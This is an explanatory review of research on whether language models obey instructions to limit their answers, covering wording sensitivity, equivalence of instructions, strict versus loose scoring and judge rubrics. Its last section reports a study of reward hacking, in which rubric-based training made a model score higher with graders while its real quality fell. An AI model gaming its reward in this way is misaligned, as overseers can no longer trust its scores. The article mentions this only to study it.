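# How wording, placement and format change whether language models obey instructions to limit their answers

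## What restraint instructions are and why their wording might matter

A prompt is the input a person gives to a language model, a program that writes a reply by predicting text one small piece at a time. In the prompt "How many days are in a leap year? Reply with the number only," the first sentence makes a request and the second is a restraint instruction, which limits what a reply or action may contain beyond what the user asked for. People phrase such limits in many ways ("answer only this", "no extras", "JSON and nothing else", "fix this bug and touch no other file"), usually for practical reasons, such as filling a spreadsheet cell that needs a number and can't use a sentence.

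Here are four replies a model might give to the leap-year prompt:

- "366"
- "Sure, happy to help! 366"
- "366, because February has 29 days instead of 28."
- "366. Would you like a list of the next few leap years?"

All four replies contain the right number, but only the first obeys the instruction. The second adds a preamble, the third an explanation, and the fourth an offer of further help. These additions are extras, meaning anything in a reply or action that the restraint instruction rules out, even if it is true, polite or useful. Correctness is scored separately from restraint, because a reply can be wrong and still obey the instruction, as "365" would here.

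Either a checker or a judge can assign the restraint score, depending on the instruction. A checker is a fixed program that decides whether an output complies, while a judge is a person or language model that decides by reading it. For the leap-year prompt, a checker could be one line of code that accepts only digits. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, built 541 prompts from 25 kinds of instruction that a simple deterministic program can verify. Such programs take few resources to run and give reproducible verdicts on explicit constraints, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out, while other benchmarks use language-model judges to rate the quality of open-ended replies. A checker suits "Reply with the number only", but "Explain leap years, but don't go beyond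 what I asked" needs a judge because nobody can list in advance every sentence that would go beyond the request.

The compliance rate is the share of outputs that satisfy the instruction. Take *N* requests, attach the restriction in one particular wording *w*, and collect *K* replies to each. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th reply to the *i*-th request, and the checker *V* returns 1 for a compliant output and 0 for any other, then

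$$C_w = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} V(y_{ij})$$

This follows the set-up of Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), whose preprint *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* covers exact word counts and similar constraints, which are closely related to restraint. Their checker covers the complete visible output, including headings and framing text, so an added "Sure!" counts against the model. When Zhan and colleagues held the requests, the model and *V* fixed and replaced *w* with another sentence that exactly the same outputs would satisfy, *C* changed.

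A language model uses the exact text it is given to compute probabilities for what comes next. Two logically equivalent sentences are still different strings, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they will produce the same probabilities.

### What can vary while the restriction stays the same

An evaluator can alter a prompt in at least four ways without changing what the restriction permits.

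| What varies | Leap-year prompt, one version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the restriction | "Reply with the number only." | "Your reply must contain nothing except the number." |
| Place of the restriction | After the question | Before the question, or in the system prompt |
| Layout | Both sentences on one line | The restriction on its own line under a heading |
| Wording of the request | "How many days are in a leap year?" | "Tell me how long a leap year is, in days." |

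The system prompt in the second row is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A company that builds a product on a model typically puts its own rules for the model there.

The rows of the table are harder to separate in an experiment. Rewording an instruction usually changes its length too, and moving a restriction into the system prompt often means rewriting it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as measurements of the same thing only if the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method all stay constant.

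Chance differs from all four. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software should pick the most likely token every time, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds "at least theoretically". *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the variation that remains in practice to hardware effects such as concurrency on graphics processors, and notes that users cannot set GPT-5's temperature.

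*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Altering the inputs raised the figures to 57% and 27%. These figures count any difference in the text, so they probably overstate how often compliance would change. For example, "Sure! 366" and "Of course! 366" count as distinct outputs, but both break an instruction to give only the number.

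Chance can look like an effect of wording. Suppose a model told to answer with only a number does so with probability 0.8 under each of two wordings. If a question is asked once under each wording, the two results will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If 100 such questions are asked once under each wording, the difference between the two compliance rates has a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a 5-point gap. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes much of the prompting literature for this reason. When researchers generate only one response per prompt, they can mistake sampling variability for an effect of the prompt.

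The remedy is to repeat every prompt and split the variance. For a score *A* on question *x* with random seed ε, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the standard decomposition

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between questions, since some are more likely to draw an explanation than others. The second is the variance between repeated replies to the same question. A study of wording also needs a term for the prompt variant, which it can estimate only with several variants and several replies to each.

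### Early research on prompt sensitivity

Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" when a model's performance changes with how its prompt is worded or arranged. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that this became widely visible with GPT-3, whose performance changed drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the solved examples in it. Prompts that contain such examples are called "few-shot" prompts.

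The best-known measurement concerns formatting alone. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared variants of prompt formats such as "Passage: … || Answer: …". They counted formats as equivalent if the labels were the same and only the capitals, the separators after the labels or the spacer between the fields differed. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten equivalent formats and computed the spread, meaning the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B and, in a search over 320 formats per task, 88 points for the larger LLaMA-2-70B. In one task, sorting short passages by type of stereotype, dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.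 The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5, with 320 formats per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested the effect of wording, as Sclar and colleagues had done for punctuation. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions, for about 6.5 million test instances in all. Where an instruction asked for a word that "excludes" a given letter, changing the verb to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model of the same family, by 46. In 15 of 25 tasks, they also found pairs of paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They concluded that a score from a single instruction is not very informative, and called for evaluation over many prompts, with a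 summary statistic that fits the purpose. For example, the best prompt's score matters to a developer who will ship one fixed template, while the average matters to someone assessing a model's robustness.

Neither study set out to measure restraint. Both asked whether answers were right, and their scoring methods treat extras in odd ways. Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, which looks at whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options. No reply exists under that method, so no extra can appear in it. Their alternative was to check whether the output begins with the right answer. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for the tasks they took from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Applied to the leap-year replies, with one wrong answer added, the methods come apart:

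| Reply | Begins with the answer | Matches the answer exactly | Judge of correctness | Restraint checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "366" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "Sure, happy to help! 366" | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| "366, because February has 29 days…" | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| "366. Would you like a list…" | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| "365" | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Exact matching gives credit only when an answer is correct and contains nothing extra, so a single score measures both ability and restraint. Some of the swings in scores in the early literature may therefore reflect changes in restraint that researchers recorded as changes in ability. We cannot tell how many from the published scores.

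In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and argued that rigid scoring had produced much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. Under probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science quiz ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a language model judged the replies instead. This is a serious objection to the early numbers, but perhaps not a complete one, because when human annotators read a sample of the replies, they found that at least one of the twelve templates still changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions.

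The objection mostly does not apply to restraint instructions. Hua and colleagues wanted a judge that assesses the answer regardless of how it is presented, and on one benchmark they told it to "Ignore all explanation". But "reply with the number only" forbids explanation. If rewording that restriction changes a model's reply from "366" to "A leap year has 366 days", the model is stable by their measure even though it has stopped obeying the instruction. Their result can therefore be right about modern models' answers without settling whether wording affects what models add to them. Recent reviews do not treat even the older problem of sensitivity to phrasing as solved. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) lists degradation under unfamiliar phrasings among the known faults of instruction-tuned models, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* reports that the sensitivity persists in newer systems in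 other forms, including sensitivity to the requested output format.

### A benchmark that asked for only the answer

In *MultiLoKo*, a preprint from Meta, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tested what models know about local topics in 31 languages. To allow automatic scoring, they told the models to produce only what each question called for, such as a number, a place or a name. This incidentally tested a restraint instruction of the leap-year kind, and many of the models handled it badly.

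Base models, which have only been pretrained on a large body of text to predict text, followed the instruction well. Chat models, which are base models turned into assistants by further training called post-training, did worse. They wrote whole sentences when the prompt had asked for only a year, or put "answer is" before the answer, as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 did for the vast majority of English questions. In Japanese they often added the polite verb "desu", because a bare fragment sounds rude. Hupkes and Bogoychev wrote code to strip what they could, but the base version still scored higher on exact matches for all four models they tested in both versions. The base and chat versions scored 34.3% and 27.7% respectively for Llama 3.1 405B, and 19.7% and 2.5% for Qwen2.5 72B. Hupkes and Bogoychev attributed the general pattern partly to poor instruction following and partly to needless refusals.

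The most extreme case was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered the English questions with long step-by-step reasoning that the scoring code could not parse, and scored 4.8% on them. The problem appeared in no other language, and the model's average over all 31 languages was 26.9%.

The base models saw five solved examples before each question, while the chat models saw none. Those examples strongly hinted at what a bare answer looks like, so they may explain as much of the difference as post-training does. The exact-match scores also aren't compliance rates, because a bare wrong answer fails just as a wordy right one does. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all the chat models are now old.

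The benchmark also did not vary the wording within a language. Linguists wrote a separate prompt for each of the 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev say they did not systematically search for better ones. They report that in English they could not get Claude to give only the answer "with the used prompt". They tried only one English wording, so it is unclear whether another with the same meaning would have worked.

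## When two wordings ask for the same restraint, and what counts as an extra

Another English prompt with the same meaning might have got bare answers out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test that, a researcher first needs a rule for when two restraint instructions mean the same thing. A workable rule compares the outputs that each instruction allows. For a request *x*, let *S*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) be the set of all outputs that satisfy wording *w*. Two wordings *w* and *v* are equivalent if

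$$S_w(x) = S_v(x) \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ in the test}$$

"Reply with the number only" and "Your reply must contain nothing except the number" are equivalent, because no reply could obey one and break the other. Plenty of instructions that people use interchangeably are not. Here are four of them, each set against four replies to "How many days are in a leap year?":

| Instruction | "366" | "A leap year has 366 days." | "366, assuming you mean the Gregorian calendar." | "366. Would you like a list of the next few leap years?" |
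|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply with the number and nothing else" | obeys | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| "Answer only the question" | obeys | obeys | unclear | breaks |
| "No extras" | obeys | unclear | breaks | breaks |
| "Be brief" | obeys | obeys | obeys | obeys |

"Reply with the number and nothing else" limits the form of the reply, so it rules out even a plain sentence. "Answer only the question" limits the content, so it allows a plain sentence. Whether it allows the caveat is debatable. Leap years in the Hebrew calendar have an extra month, so one reader could call the caveat part of a correct answer and another a digression. "No extras" excludes the caveat more clearly, but a strict reader might also object to "A leap year has", which only repeats the question. "Be brief" limits only length, and all four replies are short.

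A model that ignored these instructions completely might give the same mix of replies to each one, with 40 of every 100 being the bare number, 30 being full sentences, 20 carrying the caveat and 10 ending with the offer. Its compliance rate would be 40% for "Reply with the number and nothing else", 70% to 90% for "Answer only the question", 40% to 70% for "No extras" and 100% for "Be brief". The wording gap, which is the compliance rate under the best wording minus the rate under the worst, would be 60 percentage points even though the model behaved identically under every wording.

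The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write *P*<sub>w</sub>(*A*) for the probability that the model produces an output in the set *A* when the prompt contains wording *w*. The difference between two compliance rates then splits into two parts:

$$P_w(S_w) - P_v(S_v) = \underbrace{P_w(S_w) - P_v(S_w)}_{\text{change in replies}} + \underbrace{P_v(S_w) - P_v(S_v)}_{\text{change in standard}}$$

When two wordings are equivalent, the standard doesn't change, so any difference comes from what the model wrote. The imaginary model's replies don't change, so the entire 60-point difference comes from the change in standard.

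Scoring all four instructions with the same checker doesn't make the comparison valid, because the instructions ask for different things and should get different responses. Suppose a model answers "Reply with the number and nothing else" with "366", and "Answer only the question" with "A leap year has 366 days." It has obeyed both instructions, but a checker that accepts only digits would score it 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

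### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

Exact word counts are easy to check. Zhan and colleagues compared sentences such as "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". An evaluator can check replies to both by splitting them at the spaces and counting the pieces. But using the same checker guarantees only that both sets of replies are held to the same standard. The digits-only checker would also run on replies to "Be brief", and its scores wouldn't show that "Be brief" doesn't ask for digits. Someone therefore also has to read the instructions to see whether they ask for the same thing. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each wording required exactly the stated number of words, and all five read two of the wordings alike even though models obeyed them at different rates.

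For an instruction such as "answer only this", raters probably need to see replies as well, because the disagreements are about borderline cases like the Gregorian caveat. The raters could fill in a table like the one above, and the evaluator could keep only the wordings whose rows match. The closest published validation work is on related problems.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) test whether a language model acting as a judge returns the same verdict under two equivalent phrasings of its instructions. They report that in an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew after review, the phrasings were not always equivalent because one template for judging factual claims reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that assessed the claims consistently would therefore have appeared to contradict itself, and the error inflated the measured disagreement for every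 judge.

Their new preprint adds an automatic audit. Both templates in a pair must request the same set of answers and give each answer the same meaning. They must also use their own task's vocabulary and not be near-duplicates. All 20 templates pass, but Bellibatlu and colleagues say that passing doesn't prove that two templates ask for the same judgement. In one pair, one template ends with "Answer YES or NO only" and the other with "Answer with one word: YES or NO". These restraint instructions are equivalent because both allow the same two outputs. But one template asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate", and a structural check can't establish that the two questions always have the same answer.

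Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, tried to automate more of the checking. (The work appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.) They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 write up to five paraphrases of a sentence, each making one specified kind of change, and then ran three filters:

- An adherence filter compares the edits, the parts of speech or the style, to check that the paraphrase made the requested change and no other.
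- A similarity filter uses numerical scores of how close two sentences are, to check that the meaning survived.
- A realism filter compares how predictable the two sentences are to a language model, as a stand-in for whether the paraphrase sounds natural.

If no candidate paraphrase passes all three checks, the original sentence stays in the test. This keeps out some bad paraphrases, but it can also make a model look less sensitive to wording than it is, because some of the supposed variants are the original prompt.

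Human raters labelled 4,452 of the paraphrases, and the table below compares the filters' decisions with theirs. Precision is the share of paraphrases accepted by the filters that the raters also accepted, and recall is the share of rater-approved paraphrases that the filters accepted. Kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It has two values because Chataigner and colleagues report it separately for GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's paraphrases.

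| Kind of change | Precision | Recall | Raters' kappa (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 93% | 90% | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Prepositions | 89% | 91% | 0.76, 0.92 |
| African American English | 83% | 76% | 0.45, 0.59 |
| Synonyms | 67% | 91% | 0.23, 0.16 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 43% | 72% | 0.51, 0.33 |

Raters judged more than half of the voice changes that passed the filters to be bad. They judged one in three synonym changes to be bad, but that figure is shaky because their agreement on synonyms was little better than chance. Most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, which matters less for equivalence than whether it meant the same thing.

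These filters would need changes before anyone used them on restraint instructions. Chataigner and colleagues paraphrased the passages and questions of two multiple-choice tests and left the rest of each prompt alone. Similarity scores are also risky for judging restraint instructions, because one word can change what a reply may contain. "Reply with only the number" and "Reply first with the number" share nearly all their words, but the second allows any amount of explanation after the number.

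### Strict and loose scoring

Even when two wordings are equivalent, the scoring can create or hide a difference in how often models appear to obey them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* defines two scores for its IFEval benchmark. The strict score checks the reply as the model wrote it. The loose score checks the original reply and seven edited versions, and passes the reply if any of the eight passes. The edited versions use every combination of three edits: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line.

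There was a sensible reason for this. If an instruction asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text search fails a reply that most people would accept. The line deletions are there to skip introductions such as "Sure, here it is:" and closings such as "Hope it helps." Now apply both scores to the leap-year question with a digits-only checker:

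| Reply | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| "366" | pass | pass |
| "366" between asterisks, for bold | fail | pass |
| "Sure, here it is:" on its own line, then "366" | fail | pass |
| "366", then "Hope it helps." on its own line | fail | pass |
| "Sure, here it is: 366" on a single line | fail | fail |
| "366", then two lines of explanation | fail | fail |

"Sure, here it is:" is an extra whether or not it has its own line, but the loose score discounts it only when it does. If the whole reply is on one line, deleting that line leaves nothing to check. Suppose a model adds this preamble to every reply, on a separate line under one wording and on the same line as the answer under an equivalent wording. Strict compliance is 0% for both wordings, but loose compliance is 100% for the first and 0% for the second, a gap of 100 points caused only by line breaks. If instead one wording always produces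 a preamble on a separate line and the other never produces one, the gap is 100 points under the strict score and zero under the loose score.

Some of IFEval's instructions require restraint. One requires the model to repeat the request before answering and adds "do not say anything before repeating the request". Another specifies a closing phrase and adds "No other words should follow this phrase." As the loose score is defined, a reply still passes if it has a one-line greeting before the repeated request or a one-line sign-off after the closing phrase. The IFEval paper notes that loose scoring is likely to accept some replies that break their instructions, and presents it as a complement to the strict score.

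In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%. The differences, 2.4 and 3.9 points, are the shares of prompts that passed only after the loose score's edits, and they don't separate failures caused by bold type from those caused by chatty introductions. They probably understate how often such extras break restraint instructions, because many IFEval instructions, such as including certain keywords, allow a preamble. A test made only of restraint instructions could show a much larger difference.

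Both scores are still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives both. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives only strict accuracy in its main results, and its example for the loose score is a preamble before correctly formatted JSON (a standard data format). An instruction to give "JSON and nothing else" forbids that preamble, so a restraint test should use the strict score or something near it. A reasonable compromise is to remove formatting marks and stray spaces before checking, but keep every word.

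### How much sensitivity comes from rigid scoring

The loose score ignores a few differences in presentation, while the judge used by Hua and colleagues was meant to ignore presentation altogether. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply. In their EMNLP 2025 paper, Hua and colleagues call the older scoring methods "heuristic". On multiple-choice tests, these methods compare the probabilities of the answer options. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they measure word overlap with a reference answer. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program extracts the final answer and simplifies the algebra.

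Apart from the swings in accuracy, they looked at whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means that two templates give identical rankings, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Averaged over all pairs of the twelve templates, with the same models under both methods, the correlations were:

| Benchmark | Models | Heuristic scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
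| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result suggests that programs can score as steadily as judges if they recognise different ways of writing the same answer. The effect also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation across templates fell from 14 points to under 2 when a judge did the scoring.

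The evidence against rigid scoring is good, though less uniform than the paper's conclusion suggests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the judge's rankings of the four open models still correlated at only 0.50 across templates. Adding three commercial models raises the correlation to 0.90, but those models are probably strong enough to rank highest under any template. The paper also says that Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge still varied by 17 points under the judge, with a standard deviation of half a point. The 17 looks like a misprint, presumably for 1.7, because twelve values spread over 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.

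NarrativeQA is the best dataset for checking whether the argument extends to restraint, because most of its twelve templates contain restraint instructions. These include "Do not provide any explanation", "No commentary permitted" and "just a phrase, no fluff". Hua and colleagues therefore collected replies to these wordings on the same questions, but neither scoring method measured whether the models complied with them.

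The word-overlap score did register extras indirectly. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. With "366" as the reference, the reply "366" scores 1. The reply "366, because February has 29 days instead of 28" has nine words, of which one matches, so *P* is 1/9, *R* is 1 and the score drops to 0.2. A judge that looks only for a matching answer gives both replies full marks. When the judge made the NarrativeQA rankings more stable, some of the variation it removed may have been real variation in how much the models added. The published scores can't show how much, because overlap also falls when a model merely uses different words ("Fifty years" scores 0.5 against "50 years").

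Anyone could rescore those replies for extras, but the comparison would still mix differences in meaning with differences in wording. "No commentary permitted" prohibits commentary, "No need to explain why" makes the explanation optional, and "Keep it short" limits length. The templates also vary in tone, from a courtroom deposition to a fairy tale.

Part of the objection still applies. A digits-only checker fails "366." because of the full stop, so if one wording leads models to add full stops and another doesn't, the resulting gap in scores has nothing to do with restraint. To avoid this, an evaluator can decide beforehand which differences are harmless and have people check a sample. Hua and colleagues checked their judge by having three students label replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Agreement between the judge and the students was high overall, with a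 kappa of 0.92, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, the benchmark with the restraint wordings.

People also ignore extras when instructed to. The annotation guidelines for *SMILE* (2025), a scoring method for question answering, include an example reply that correctly names the soda in a picture as Coca-Cola, then adds its worldwide sales and number of flavours. Annotators were instructed to mark this reply "clearly correct".

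### How judges decide that something is unrequested

To apply "Answer only the question", a judge has to decide whether a caveat is part of the answer. One test is to delete the caveat and see whether the answer is still true. For nearly all readers, "366" is a true answer to how many days a leap year has, even without a mention of the Gregorian calendar. But suppose someone demands a plain yes or no on whether two medicines are safe together, and the truth is "yes, unless you have kidney disease". Deleting the condition makes the answer false for some people. Sensible judges could disagree about whether the condition is an extra or part of the answer, so the rubric (the judge's written criteria) has to specify which it is.

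Rubrics written for other purposes don't transfer easily. The codebook of *CompOrca* (2026), used to label data for training models to follow instructions, counts a caveat or warning followed by a genuine attempt as "compliance", because there the word means that the model tried the task and didn't refuse. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, is closer to a test for extras. Its judge checks for specific kinds of excess, such as more detail than the core question needs, superfluous examples or "laundry lists" of options, and gives a yes or no with an explanation of at most 20 words. Specifying the kinds of excess probably makes verdicts more consistent, but a single short caveat might not match any of them.

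The most detailed published guidance is in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons between pairs of replies. Annotators rated every reply's verbosity from 1 to 5, relative to what the prompt led them to expect. A 1, or "succinct", means the reply is as concise as it can be and contains no information beyond what the prompt requested, even if the answer is wrong. A 2 could still lose some words or details, a 3 is of intermediate length, a 4 is on the longer side, and a 5 is particularly long or detailed given the request. In the guidelines' example of a yes-or-no question, "Yes" alone is succinct, while a reply that says yes, restates the question as an answer and explains the reason is verbose.

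A rating of 1 therefore means that the response nearly or fully complied with "answer only this", whether or not the answer is correct. The rest of the scale is less useful for measuring restraint because it combines length, wordiness and added content. "366, assuming you mean the Gregorian calendar" would probably get a 2, but so might a long-winded sentence that adds no information. An evaluator using the scale could count only the 1s as compliant.

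The guidelines then tell annotators that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on which reply they prefer. Irrelevant detail counts against a reply under "coherence" and a missed requirement under "correctness", while relevant additional explanations count in its favour. If a user asks for only a number and the reply adds a useful explanation, the annotator has a reason to penalise it and a reason to reward it. The guidelines rank correctness above coherence, so the penalty should outweigh the reward. Few annotators are likely to have faced such a clear case, though, since replies averaged about 1,700 characters. Agreement between annotators was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89), but that figure measures agreement on preferences after Wang and colleagues had removed outlying ratings, not how consistently people used the verbosity scale.

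A language-model judge may also be sensitive to how its prompt is worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this with 880 items and 25 judges. They had each judge repeat its verdict under the identical prompt, and subtracted this self-agreement from its agreement across two wordings, so that ordinary randomness wouldn't count as an effect of wording. Rewording lowered agreement on all four of their tasks, and on two the loss exceeded the threshold they had set for practical importance. The largest loss, roughly three times the next, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. This is some reason to ask a judge of restraint for a yes or no, but not a strong one, because coherence remained the least stable task even after they collapsed the ratings into two categories.

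*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with ten questions, two judges and two equivalent judging prompts. Each prompt was run 20 times, and the reply the judge chose most often differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Neither study asked its judges to look for extras, so both are indirect evidence about restraint.

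In a study of restraint wordings, a judge given the user's whole prompt may score the same reply differently when the tested wording changes. The evaluator can reduce this risk by hiding the tested instruction and giving the judge one fixed statement of the limit, such as "The reply may contain only the number." To measure the effect, the evaluator can give the judge identical replies with each of the tested wordings.

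## Why assistants go past a stated limit

Language models often add extras after a user has told them not to, and the usual explanation is that they learned the habit in post-training. The people or models that rate replies during post-training tend to penalize omissions more than additions, since leaving out a necessary warning can do harm, while a needless one wastes a few seconds of reading. A model trained on such ratings should learn to add warnings by default. If this explanation is right, an instruction such as "Reply with the number only" has to suppress a trained habit, and it fails when the habit is stronger. Models may then obey some wordings of the same instruction more often than others because those wordings suppress the habit better.

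### How common the habit is

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models write when a short answer would do. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts: 126 factual questions such as "Who wrote 1984?", 118 requests for a single line of code or a command, and 60 messages too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of emoji. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt, then counted how many more characters each model used. They tested 76 models without a system prompt.

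On the factual questions, the median excess ranged from 8.5 characters for GPT-5 to 1,125.5 for a reasoning version of Qwen-Plus. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both went over by about 50 characters, which is roughly the length added by answering in a full sentence. ("The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter".) DeepSeek V3.2, at 303 characters, added whole sentences. The excess also depended on the kind of request. GPT-5 added the least on factual questions but wrote a median of 272.5 extra characters in response to vague messages, where a short request for clarification would have been enough.

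Borisov and colleagues report that newer models tend to write slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess length across 57 models. With so few models, this could easily be due to chance, as the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall excess, and the newest models tested date from December 2025.

YapBench's prompts don't forbid the additional text, so it doesn't count as an extra. The benchmark measures how much text an instruction to limit the answer would have to prevent, but it doesn't test whether such an instruction would work. Borisov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even though the prompts explicitly asked for concise answers.

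*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions that contradict the conventions of their training data. It focused on supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Annotators who prepare these examples usually comment their code, for instance, and put advice in lists. The test's 1,012 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, ask for the opposite of such conventions. Language models scored the replies, and in validation their scores matched human experts' scores 98% of the time.

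Two of the eight prompt types are close to restraint instructions. One asks for code without comments, and the published example also includes the instruction "Do not include any text outside of the code block." The other forbids ordinary formatting such as lists or paragraph breaks. On the English prompts, the 22 models scored between 62% and 86% on code without comments and between 16% and 73% on formatting. GPT-5 scored 84% and 73%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 80% and 47%.

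Models that reason before answering did better overall, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute to the chance to reconsider a habitual response. The advantage was less clear when models were asked to write code without comments. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored lower than the ordinary version on the English prompts (80% against 85%) but higher on the Chinese ones (83% against 71%).

Most models can produce a compliant reply at least occasionally. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues drew 32 replies to each prompt and kept the best one, four of the five models tested approached or exceeded a score of 90. This is consistent with models exceeding limits out of habit, but it is weak evidence, because even a model that complied only 10% of the time would have a 97% chance of producing at least one compliant reply in 32 attempts.

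The benchmark also lacks matched prompts that ask for the conventional version of each task. Some of its requests may be hard in themselves. One asks for descriptions of at least 23 high-protein foods without bullet points, which would be awkward for a person too. *Inverse IFEval* infers the role of training from the kinds of examples in training data, and its experiments did not vary the training.

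### How training could create it

One way to post-train a model is to have it write replies, have a second model mark them against a rubric, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this method on medical and science questions. All the criteria in their rubrics carried positive weights, so the reward for a reply is

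$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

A rubric of this kind for the leap-year question might give 5 points for the number 366, 2 for explaining that February has an extra day, and 1 for mentioning that most century years are not leap years. The reply "366" would score 5/8. A reply that covers all three points would score 8/8, even if it ended with an offer of further help. Unless a criterion rewards brevity, a reply loses points for omitting a listed item but not for adding anything else.

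Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards like this, using a reliable model as the grader. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges comparing overall quality without a rubric preferred the original. The gains came mostly from completeness and from criteria that check whether something is present, while conciseness and relevance declined. The researchers describe the link between such criteria and longer replies as a correlation, and they did not test whether the trained model had become worse at obeying limits.

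Modern reward models, which score replies during training, do not all favour longer replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. Four of the five picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. For example, a reward model from AllenAI based on Llama 8B was right 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth, an older model called DeBERTa, was right 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. The preference for concise mathematics may not extend to advice, where additional information is more often useful.

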